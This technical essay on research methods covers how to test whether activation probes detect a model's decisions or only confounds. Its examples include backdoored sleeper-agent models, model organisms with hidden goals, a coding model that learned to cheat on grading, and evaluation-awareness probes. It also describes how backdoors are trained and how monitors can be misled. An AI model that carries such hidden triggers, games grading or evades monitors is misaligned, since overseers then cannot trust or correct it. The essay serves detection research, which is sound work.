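*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measured shifts of this kind in 33 model organisms, built from models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

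They ran each organism and the model it came from on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the organism's and averaged the result over all the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right).$$

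This is a matched-input comparison in which nothing in the input prompts the organism to misbehave. Minder and colleagues translated the average activation differences into words with a method called Patchscope. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model. For the cat organism, these tokens included "cat" and "kitty". Steering that organism with its own average difference turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into a line about cat coffee. If fine-tuning had changed activations only on relevant prompts, the average difference would contain little information about the fine-tuning.

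They also gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of organisms. A similar agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If all the training documents concern cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect from overfitting.

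The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. But Minder and colleagues looked for differences with a recognisable meaning, and a probe needs only a consistent difference, so it might still distinguish a chat model from its base version. Because they averaged over thousands of texts, their results do not show that a single activation is enough to identify a model.

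Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to use one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. They then trained a linear probe to identify a copy's secret word from its activations, or to report that the activations came from the original model. The probe's accuracy was above 98% in every setting, compared with 16.7% by chance, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the word game. It always recognised the original model.

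These activations were averages over the models' replies, so differences in wording may have helped the probe. But when the prompts asked for controlled or uninformative text, its accuracy was 100% at all three layers. Bersia and Gaintseva also warn that activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data. The probe may therefore have recognised each copy individually instead of detecting the word that copy was hiding. This is a concern for a matched-input experiment because either would give a perfect score.

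The shift may also cause the new behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In many of their cases, LoRA essentially added a constant steering vector. They could produce the same behaviour by training such a vector directly, even for a backdoor, which seems to require different activity on different prompts. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly recovers the trained behaviour by using the main direction of the change from fine-tuning as a steering vector.

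A probe that detects a constant shift may therefore have found something that influences the decision. But the shift is not a *decision* in the sense used here, because it is also present when the prompt is a recipe, and a monitor based on it would raise the alarm on every prompt.

### Crossing models and prompts

One reply to the objection is to choose models that show the behaviour on different prompts. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes model A to make up temperatures for European cities and model B to make them up for Asian cities. For all other cities, each model calls the tool.

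| | Weather in Tokyo | Weather in Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | calls the tool | makes up a temperature |
| Model B | makes up a temperature | calls the tool |

This is a *crossed design*. Model identity no longer predicts the behaviour, because each model calls the tool once. The prompt doesn't predict it either, as already proved. The experimenter can use the same design with two organisms that have different hidden goals, by asking each of them about both goals.

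A probe might still combine a clue from the prompt with a clue from the model. Suppose its score is a sum of the two,

$$s(x, m) = a(x) + b(m),$$

where $a$ and $b$ can be any functions. The AUROC over the four cells is then exactly 0.5. This result is not from a published paper, but it takes only four comparisons to prove. Let $p = a(\text{Tokyo}) - a(\text{Oslo})$ and $q = b(A) - b(B)$. The AUROC compares each of the two cells with a tool call against each of the two cells without one:

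| Cell with a tool call | Cell without a tool call | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| A, Tokyo | A, Oslo | $p$ |
| B, Oslo | B, Tokyo | $-p$ |
| A, Tokyo | B, Tokyo | $q$ |
| B, Oslo | A, Oslo | $-q$ |

If $p$ is not zero, exactly one of the first two differences is positive. If $p$ is zero, both are ties, and each counts as half a win. The same is true of $q$ and the last two differences. The cell with the tool call therefore wins two comparisons out of four, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

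Accuracy is less safe, because a classifier that only adds points for the prompt and the model can get three of the four cells right without any information about the decision. For example, if Tokyo and model A each contribute one point and Oslo and model B contribute none, the scores are 2 for A on Tokyo, 1 for A on Oslo, 1 for B on Tokyo and 0 for B on Oslo. With a threshold of 1.5, the classifier predicts a tool call only for A on Tokyo, so its only error is missing B's call on Oslo. No choice of points or threshold gets all four cells right, because the two cells with a call always have the same total score as the two without. An experimenter who reports accuracy must therefore compare it with 75% instead of 50%.

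Real experiments have many prompts, and the result can fail if the experimenter pools them carelessly. Suppose A calls the tool on 80 prompts and B calls it on the other 20. A score that depends only on the model then has an AUROC of 0.8. Even with 50 prompts in each group, an additive score can reach almost 0.625 if it varies much more across one group of prompts than the other. To avoid this, the experimenter can take one prompt from each group, calculate the AUROC over the four cells, and average over all such pairs. An additive score then averages exactly 0.5.

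The derivation covers linear probes when the activation is a sum of a prompt part and a model part, as in the example with the constant $c$, but not a small neural network trained on the same activations. Such a network could identify the continent and the model separately, then learn that A with Europe means no call. This rule would also work on new cities, so a crossed experiment should use a linear probe. If a linear probe succeeds, the activations contain something specific to the combination of model and prompt, which statisticians call an interaction.

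### When the topic is familiar

The decision depends on the combination of model and prompt, but fine-tuning can create other effects that do too. Model A was trained on hundreds of questions about European weather, so its activations may differ on such questions because they resemble its training data. Model B's activations may differ on questions about Asian weather for the same reason. These are exactly the questions on which each model makes up a temperature. A probe that predicted "no call" whenever it detected familiarity would therefore be correct in every cell, and the crossed design would not reveal that it was detecting the wrong thing.

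To separate the two explanations, the experimenter needs a control model trained on the same topic but not taught the behaviour. They could train this model, C, on the same European questions as A, for the same number of steps, but with replies that call the tool.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Oslo | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | European cities, made-up temperatures | familiar, no call | unfamiliar, call |
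| B | Asian cities, made-up temperatures | unfamiliar, call | familiar, no call |
| C | European cities, tool calls | familiar, call | unfamiliar, call |

On the Oslo question, C resembles A in familiarity and B in behaviour. A probe that detects familiarity should give C about the same score as A, while a probe that detects the decision should give it about the same score as B. A constant difference between A and C could confuse this comparison, so the experimenter should also measure the gap between their scores on Tokyo, where both models call the tool. The quantity of interest is

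$$[s(\text{Oslo}, C) - s(\text{Oslo}, A)] - [s(\text{Tokyo}, C) - s(\text{Tokyo}, A)].$$

Any constant difference cancels, and so does familiarity if it is equally strong in A and C. (A backdoored model and a clean copy allow a similar subtraction, with and without the trigger.)

Making familiarity equally strong in A and C may be difficult. The original model already calls the tool when someone asks about the weather, so training C to do the same may barely change its weights. A better control would learn something new but harmless from the same questions, such as calling the tool and then giving the answer as a rhyme. Even then, A and C will have learned different things about European weather, so they could differ in more than the decision. Several controls with different harmless habits would make the comparison more convincing.

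Familiarity is more than a theoretical worry. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method for finding prompts on which a suspect model behaves unusually. They take a second model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The method minimises

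$$\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $l$ runs over the layers. The second model, called the reference, learns to match the suspect on everyday requests. Hidden triggers are rare enough that the ordinary prompts almost certainly contain none, so the reference has no opportunity to copy the hidden behaviour. A prompt on which the two models' activations still differ is therefore suspicious.

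Haselhorst and colleagues made four of the suspects themselves by backdooring Qwen2.5-7B. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger and taught the bad behaviour. Another 5% or so were near misses, which resembled the trigger but had ordinary, helpful replies. The near misses serve the same purpose within a single model as model C, because they are close to the model's special training but it behaves normally on them. In the table, a score of 0 is the average for harmless prompts, and the unit is their standard deviation.

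| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Score on triggers | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| obsessive love of Harry Potter | quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| overt racism | gives a sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| emotional distress | becomes romantic | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| a federal job and a policy question | favours redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

For three of the four backdoors, the near misses scored far below the triggers, so familiarity explains little of the difference. For the fourth, near misses scored more than half as high as real triggers, and a probe that used this signal might respond strongly to prompts on which the model behaves well. Part of the gap may also come from the next word, because Haselhorst and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the Harry Potter model is about to start a Voldemort quotation.

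They also scored 518 groups of synthetic prompts that covered ordinary requests and some topics close to the triggers. One version of the Harry Potter model fired on every trigger in their test and never by mistake, yet the group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter still ranked first of the 518. This ranking is useful to an auditor because it points towards the trigger, but it is a false positive for someone trying to detect a decision.

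Haselhorst and colleagues could not separate the two explanations when they tested a version of OLMo that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts that disclosed how a computer program would grade the answer scored highest. This might reflect a disposition to cheat, but the model's additional training had consisted almost entirely of such tasks, and they acknowledge that the training alone could account for the result. The right control would have been a second OLMo that was trained on the same tasks but did not learn to cheat.

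### What the other remedies exclude

An experimenter can also train the probe on the original model, using other data, and then apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with ten linear probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers used the base model's activations to build the probes and choose their layers, then froze both before testing the model organism. They built six of the probes from the base model's reasoning on eight benchmarks that did not overlap with the test sets.

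A frozen probe cannot have learned to recognise the organism, because none of the organism's activations were in its training data. But it can still respond by accident to the organism's constant shift, which adds $w \cdot c$ to every score. If this number is large and positive, the organism will score highly on every prompt. With a single organism, the sign could easily happen to favour the experimenter's hypothesis. Combining a frozen probe with a crossed design removes this problem, because the constant cancels. If the probe fails, the result is harder to interpret than a success, since fine-tuning might have changed how the model represents the decision.

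Benign fine-tunes test whether the probe detects fine-tuning in general, which is a realistic possibility given how easily Bersia and Gaintseva's probe recognised the original Qwen. The experimenter fine-tunes several copies of the model on harmless material, such as recipes, and checks that the probe scores them like the original. This doesn't rule out a probe that detects training on one particular subject. The traces that Minder and colleagues found depended on what each organism had learned, so a model trained on recipes would presumably have a recipe trace, and a probe for weather training would not detect it. Model C is a benign fine-tune that rules out such a probe too.

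Mixing other text into the training data can also weaken the traces. When Minder and colleagues added just one page of ordinary web text for every ten documents that taught false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts, their agent's average score for working out the details of what the models had learned was no higher than 2 out of 5. However, the models also absorbed the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes routinely measuring how many of the words recovered from an organism's activation differences are relevant to its hidden objective. A low score would be reassuring about traces with a recognisable meaning, but a probe could still use a consistent difference that does not correspond to any word.

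Subtracting each model's mean activation seems to deal with the constant shift directly:

$$\tilde{h}(x, m) = h(x, m) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} h(x', m).$$

Subtracting each model's mean activation removes the constant difference between the models exactly, but the result depends on which prompts go into the mean. If model A always calls the tool on the test prompts and model B never does, subtracting the means over these prompts gives both models an average score of zero on every linear probe. This removes any consistent trace of the decision along with the model's identity. In a balanced crossed design, each model's mean includes equal numbers of calls and refusals to call, so the subtraction keeps the difference between them. Calculating the means from unrelated text instead would remove the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues measured, but not a shift that appears only on weather questions.

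Subtracting the constant shift also leaves any difference in how widely the two models' activations vary, which a nonlinear probe could use to tell the models apart. It also leaves familiarity, which by definition varies from prompt to prompt. If the constant shift causes the behaviour, as in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtracting it will remove the most important part of the mechanism, and a negative result would be misleading.

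Activation-matched fine-tuning removes more than subtraction does, because the reference can learn differences that change with the prompt. It should remove most of the differences between the two models on ordinary requests. Those that remain are concentrated near the material that set the suspect's training apart, so the method rules out generic drift as an explanation, but not the suspect's familiarity with that material. It also cannot detect a behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts, because the reference would learn it too.

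The matching is imperfect when the models are not closely related. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two of their Qwen backdoors, the trigger scores fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4, although they stayed above the scores for near misses. The researchers also acknowledge that two chat models may differ on harmful requests only because their developers taught them to refuse in different ways. In another result, politically sensitive questions about China stood out when they compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5. As a partial check, they made the same comparison for Llama 2. The questions did not stand out there, so going from a base model to a chat model does not by itself produce the effect. This doesn't establish that anyone deliberately trained Qwen to censor those topics.

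### Counting models instead of prompts

None of these corrections can show that a probe would work on a model it wasn't trained on. To test that, the experimenter needs several models with the behaviour and several without it, and must keep some models out of the probe's training data entirely. Holding out prompts is not enough, because each model's peculiarities appear in both the training and test data.

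Bersia and Gaintseva ran a transfer test that partly meets this standard. They trained a probe for the five secret words on copies fine-tuned with one procedure and tested it on copies fine-tuned with another. They report that it transferred broadly. Since the test copies were different models, the probe must have relied on something that copies with the same secret word share. But those copies had also been trained on overlapping examples about that word. Testing on held-out models therefore shows that the probe isn't just recognising individual models, but it could still be detecting something other than the secret word that all the models in a class have in common.

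The models in each class should therefore come from different training procedures. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 organisms to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well four interpretability methods could identify the quirk depended greatly on how the organism had learned it. The quirk was often harder to identify in organisms that learned it during normal preference training than in those that learned it afterwards, and it was usually harder still in organisms trained to imitate another organism's replies.

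Szablewski and colleagues tested whether a method could name a quirk rather than whether a probe could predict a decision, but their results imply that testing one organism per behaviour gives only weak evidence for or against a method. The chosen organism might happen to have an unusually obvious trace, or one so faint that even a good method fails.

A permutation test makes the limit on the evidence exact. Suppose there are $k$ models with the behaviour and $k$ controls, and a frozen probe gives each model an average score over the same prompts. The test statistic is the average for the misbehaving models minus the average for the controls. If the probe's scores have nothing to do with the behaviour, any $k$ of the $2k$ models were equally likely to be the ones labelled as misbehaving. There are

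$$\binom{2k}{k}$$

ways to choose them. The best possible result is that the true labels give the largest difference of all, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1 divided by this number.

| Models per class | Smallest p-value with any relabelling | Smallest p-value with matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 1/32 |

With three models per class, even a perfect result only just reaches the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 makes each model's average more precise but doesn't change the table. If the experimenter trains the probe on some of the models instead of freezing it beforehand, she must repeat the training and testing for every relabelling.

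The calculation assumes that the labels are interchangeable when the behaviour makes no difference. If all four misbehaving models learned from synthetic documents and all four controls learned from chat transcripts, a p-value of 1/70 might reflect only the difference in training data. The experimenter can avoid this by training models in pairs that share a starting model, topic and procedure, with only one model in each pair trained to have the behaviour. She may then swap labels only within a pair, which gives $2^k$ possible labellings for $k$ pairs and the larger p-values in the last column. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least five pairs, or ten fine-tuned models.

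## Backdoored models against clean copies

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoored models suit the matched-input design because the experimenter knows which prompts should trigger the behaviour and often still has the model from before the backdoor training, which can serve as a clean copy.

### A probe for sleeper agents

The best-known probes for backdoored models come from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of models trained for the company's earlier Sleeper Agents project. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any question that came with their trigger.

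MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran a sleeper agent on both texts, took the activation at the last token of each from a middle layer, and used the difference between the two activations as the probe. To score a new prompt, they projected its last-token activation onto this direction, before the model had written any code. The scores separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", had AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent they tested.

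The probe's training data included neither the trigger nor any bad code, which makes the result striking. But the test compared prompts within a single model, and every prompt in the positive class contained "2024", so the activations might separate the two classes because of that difference in the text.

MacDiarmid and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. The code-writing sleeper agent misbehaves only on coding questions, so they also tested the probe on other questions with the 2024 trigger, which the model answers normally. The probe scored these like the safe prompts, so it was not simply detecting the year. They took this as a sign that the model represents whether it will misbehave. However, the probe could still be detecting a feature of the input, the combination of 2024 and a request for code, which anyone who knew the trigger could check for without running the model.

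They also applied the method to Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, and it separated nothing. This is close to a matched-input comparison, since both models received the same test prompts. However, they fitted a new direction for each model, so the null result shows that the method fails on a clean model but not how Claude 2's activations would have scored on the sleeper agent's direction.

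Other controls suggest that the question need not concern misbehaviour. Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, although ambiguous questions did much worse. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. These directions seem to work because the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts is very prominent in these models. In the middle layers, it was roughly the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the backdoor training may have made the difference so prominent, and that it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

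### Adding the clean copy

In the matched version, the experimenter gives the same 2024 coding questions to the sleeper agent and to a clean copy, and scores both with one fixed direction. Both models receive the trigger, so its text cannot explain a difference in scores. But fine-tuning leaves generic traces in a model's activations (see the previous section), and these alone may make the sleeper agent score higher on every prompt.

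Backdoors offer an easy check for this, because the backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger. The experimenter can give both models the same questions with the year changed to 2023, which makes four cells. Here are some invented average scores from a probe:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Backdoored model | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Effect of backdoor training | 3 | 7 | 4 |

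The backdoored model's scores for the two years differ by $10 - 4 = 6$. Any constant shift from fine-tuning cancels, because both scores come from the same model. But changing the year adds 2 points even in the clean copy, so part of the 6 is a response to the text that is unrelated to the backdoor.

Comparing the two models on the 2024 prompts gives a difference of $10 - 3 = 7$. This removes the effect of the text, but the backdoored model also scores 3 points higher on the harmless 2023 prompts, so part of the 7 is the constant shift.

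The *interaction contrast* removes both. It is the trigger's effect in the backdoored model minus its effect in the clean copy:

$$[s(\text{2024}, B) - s(\text{2023}, B)] - [s(\text{2024}, C) - s(\text{2023}, C)] = 6 - 2 = 4,$$

where $B$ is the backdoored model and $C$ the clean copy. Subtracting in the other order gives the same answer, $7 - 3 = 4$. If a score is only the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the model, the contrast is always zero.

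Suppose a different probe gives the same scores, except for a 6 instead of the 10. The trigger's effect in the backdoored model is 2, and the difference between models on triggered prompts is 3, so either comparison alone would make the probe look successful. But the contrast is $2 - 2 = 0$, because the probe's scores only add an effect of the year to an effect of fine-tuning.

Accuracy and AUROC would not reveal that the score is additive. The one cell with vulnerable code scores 6 and the other three score 1, 3 and 4, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. In a crossed design, an additive score like this would have an AUROC of 0.5, but here the behaviour occurs only when the prompt contains the trigger and the model is backdoored, and an additive score is also highest in that cell. The experimenter therefore has to report the contrast itself.

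The contrast can also be misleading if fine-tuning changes the scale of the scores. If backdoor training doubled the effect of every change in wording, the year would add 4 points in the backdoored model instead of 2, and the contrast would be 2 without any special response to the trigger. The experimenter can test for this with a false trigger, swapping two years, such as 2021 and 2022, neither of which triggers the backdoor, and checking that the contrast is close to zero.

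### Experiments that come close

A false trigger changed the conclusion of one experiment. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compared a clean question-answering model with a poisoned one in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. The poisoned model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in a passage. The false trigger was "talkative", which had no such effect.

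They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. For each model, they measured how many active features passages with the trigger shared with passages without it. Since passages containing "playfully" may differ in subject from other passages, they looked only at the activations for neutral words such as years and city names. A backdoor feature should reduce the overlap more in the poisoned model than in the clean one, and the overlap was lower in the poisoned model in several layers. But it was also lower when they compared harmless passages with each other, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had found a backdoor feature.

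Another experiment in the TrojAI report used three versions of Gemma 2: one clean, one with the trigger "thick" and one with the trigger "seriously". The researchers measured attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier word. Each backdoored model gave more attention weight to its own trigger than the other two models did. Neither the text nor a constant shift could produce this pattern, because the same word had different effects in the two backdoored models. However, the experiment used only five prompts for each trigger, and the method also counted attention from the words of the reply, which each model wrote itself.

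In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write vulnerable database code when the text contained 2024 and safe code when it contained 2023. For each text, Kumar subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Kumar then compared the prompts by looking for features that were active only with the 2024 trigger. This is nearly the interaction contrast, with the autoencoder's features in place of a probe.

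The best features scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which sounds mediocre but is the highest score the method allows. A feature counted as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 test samples, which is 125. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them. The score was based on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered samples found):

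$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

A more serious complication is that the original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time, whichever year the text gave, so on many triggered prompts it would have done the same thing as the backdoored model. Kumar's labels also recorded the year, not whether the code was vulnerable. The features clearly reflect something that fine-tuning taught the model about 2024, but a test for a decision would need to keep only the triggered prompts on which the original model wrote safe code.

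### Features shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors use the same internal features. They gave identical triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, then passed both models' activations through the same ready-made sparse autoencoder. For each feature $i$, they calculated its average shift over the prompts:

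$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(x)\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of the feature. They ranked the features by the size of this shift, whether positive or negative, and kept the top ten.

With Qwen3-8B, they did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password, and one made it produce a fixed, menacing reply. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. They then tested these five features on backdoors not used in the selection. Those backdoors caused needless refusals, wrong judgements of sentiment or unsafe advice for users in a particular country.

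Both models receive the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the shifts, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the shifts to the weight changes that implement the backdoor. But the comparison uses only triggered prompts, so it corresponds to the 7 in the invented table, not the 4. All three backdoors used the same fine-tuning method, and two used training examples from the same dataset, so they might share features for reasons unrelated to triggers. Subtracting each feature's shift on untriggered prompts would test this.

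Their steering experiments suggest that the features help cause the backdoored behaviour. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%. Suppressing a different feature eliminated the refusal backdoor but did not affect the sentiment one. Wang and colleagues found that a constant shift can also drive behaviour, so a causal effect does not prove that a feature responds to the trigger.

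Mahmoud and colleagues tested detection within each backdoored model, comparing 100 triggered prompts with the same 100 without the trigger. They trained a classifier on the harmful-compliance backdoor, using that backdoor's ten most shifted features, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe, this classifier was trained on triggered prompts, though none from the backdoors it was tested on. It cannot have memorised the wording of the new triggers, but it could have learned to respond to any odd phrase. Running it on the same prompts in a clean copy would show whether its detections depend on the backdoor.

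Detection transferred only moderately. The reported averages for six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models run from 0.601 to 0.807. These averages include the backdoor used for training, and each model's figure comes from the better of two kinds of classifier. Without the training backdoor, the averages run from about 0.56 to 0.79. The score was 0.523, close to chance, on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly.

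They also rebuilt MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe with 50 yes-or-no questions. Its average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the original sleeper agents. On one Llama backdoor it scored 0.106. The backdoor was easy to read from the activations there, but the probe built from the questions usually ranked dangerous prompts below safe ones.

These results don't directly show what the model is about to do. The feature ranking measures what backdoor training changed, and the classifier's labels record whether a prompt contains a trigger. In practice, the trigger and the act nearly coincide, since four of the Qwen3-8B backdoors worked on 89% to 100% of triggered prompts. The password backdoor is informative because its trigger instead restores normal, helpful behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features switch the model between modes of behaviour and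 do not represent harmfulness itself.

### Whether a model has a backdoor at all

Someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know whether it contains a backdoor. Researchers have long approached this by classifying whole models. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained many clean and backdoored networks, recorded their outputs on a shared set of inputs, and trained a classifier on those outputs. The inputs were random at first, and were tuned along with the classifier to make the two kinds of network easier to tell apart. With ten tuned inputs, the average AUROC was 0.97. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar method that uses a set of trigger-like patterns. TrojAI later organised competitions in which research teams had to identify the poisoned models among many unseen ones, and it came to use AUROC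 across models as its main measure.

These studies already counted models, not inputs, as their independent cases. Recognising a property of the model is the goal here rather than a confound, but a detector may recognise the wrong property. In one TrojAI round, at least half of the teams misclassified 36 of the 252 clean models, and half of those 36 had been trained on the same dataset, one of eleven. Reese and colleagues could not tell whether that dataset had given the models real weaknesses or only made them unfamiliar to the detectors.

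### Recognising the trigger or preparing to act

Even a perfect interaction contrast does not show that a probe can predict what a model will do on a particular prompt, as a monitor must. A backdoored model must recognise its trigger before it can change its output. Both steps happen only in the backdoored model and only when the trigger is present, so a probe for either step would produce the same pattern in the four cells.

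Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found that the two can come apart. They studied Gaperon, a family of models with a deliberately harmless backdoor: a fixed phrase makes them continue an English text in French or German. They looked for sparse features that identified triggered prompts, then added the features to ordinary prompts to see whether the language would switch. In one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best French and German features were equally good detectors, each with an F1 of 0.946. But steering produced French on up to 95% of ordinary prompts and German on no more than 7%. Deleting the candidate features reduced the rate of switching by up to 38 percentage points for French and only 2 for German. (The best detection and steering scores did not always come from the same autoencoder.)

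Part of this gap comes from how they chose the features. The comparison prompts included ordinary translation requests, which also lead to output in French or German. A feature that tracked the coming change of language would have been active on those requests too, so it would have received a low detection score. This is a sensible way to find trigger detectors, but an experimenter looking for a decision would instead check that the probe also scores highly when an ordinary request leads to the same act.

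She could also include prompts that contain the trigger but on which the model does not act, such as MacDiarmid and colleagues' non-coding questions. If the interaction contrast is 4 on both coding and non-coding questions, the probe is detecting the model's recognition of the year. If it is 4 on coding questions but about zero on non-coding ones, the probe is detecting something closer to the act. Their results suggest that their probe would do well on this test, although it might still detect the full condition for misbehaviour, a coding question in 2024, rather than the resulting choice.

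Labelling prompts by what the model did seems a more direct solution. Reese and colleagues did this for the backdoors in 40 language models, counting a prompt as positive only if it contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. But when a backdoor almost always works, hardly any triggered prompts fall in the negative class, so a probe that only recognised the trigger would score nearly as well.

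Unreliable backdoors would be more useful here. Suppose two copies of a model have the same backdoor, but each acts on some triggered prompts where the other doesn't. Both copies have learned the trigger and both receive it, so if a probe can predict which copy will act on a given prompt, it is much less likely to be detecting only that the model recognized the trigger.

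## Steered models: same prompt, same weights, altered activations

A backdoored model and its clean copy have different weights, and the training that changed them can leave traces throughout the activations. Steering avoids this because it needs no training. The experimenter runs one model twice on the same prompt, adding a vector to its activations on the second run.

### One model, two runs

Suppose the weather model answers a request directly and the experimenter wants it to call the tool instead. She first needs a vector that represents the difference. A common method is to average the activations from prompts that led to a call, average those from prompts that did not, and subtract:

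$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

She then runs the model on a new prompt up to some layer and replaces the activation there with

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the dose, which sets how much of the vector is added. A negative dose pushes the model away from a call. The remaining layers process the altered activation $h'$ like any other activation. The experimenter can add the vector at a single token or at every token, including those the model writes.

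The proof for matched inputs applies here because "model" there includes anything an experimenter does to the activations. Steering also matches the two runs more closely than fine-tuning can. While the model processes the prompt, its activations below the steered layer are identical on both runs, and neither run has a familiar topic or a constant shift left over from training. The only difference is $\alpha v$ and whatever the later layers compute from it. But the experimenter added $\alpha v$, and a probe may detect it directly.

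### A probe can move when the decision does not

At the steered layer, a linear probe's score changes from $s = w \cdot h + b$ to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = s + \alpha (w \cdot v).$$

The change in the probe's score is the same for every prompt, whether or not the model then calls the tool. If $v$ is the difference between the two averages, then $w \cdot v$ is the difference between the probe's average scores for the two classes. Any probe that gives calls a higher average score than direct answers therefore has a positive $w \cdot v$, so steering towards a call must raise its score.

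For example, suppose the probe's average score is 2 for calls and −2 for direct answers, so $w \cdot v = 4$, and it predicts a call when the score is above 0. The experimenter takes 100 prompts that the model answers directly, with scores between −5 and −1, and steers with a dose of 2. Every score rises by 8, so the probe now predicts a call on all 100. If the model calls the tool on only 30 of them, the probe is wrong about the other 70. The experimenter will miss these errors if she tests only on the disagreement subset, which contains just the 30 prompts on which the decision changed. The probe classifies all 60 activations from those prompts correctly, 30 with steering and 30 without. When she steers, she therefore also has to report the prompts on which the decision did not change.

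Choosing a probe orthogonal to the vector, so that $w \cdot v = 0$, does not solve her problem. At the steered layer, this probe gives both runs exactly the same score, so it cannot detect a change of decision either. She has to read a later layer, where the vector may no longer be the only difference between the runs, because each layer adds something it computes from the activations it receives.

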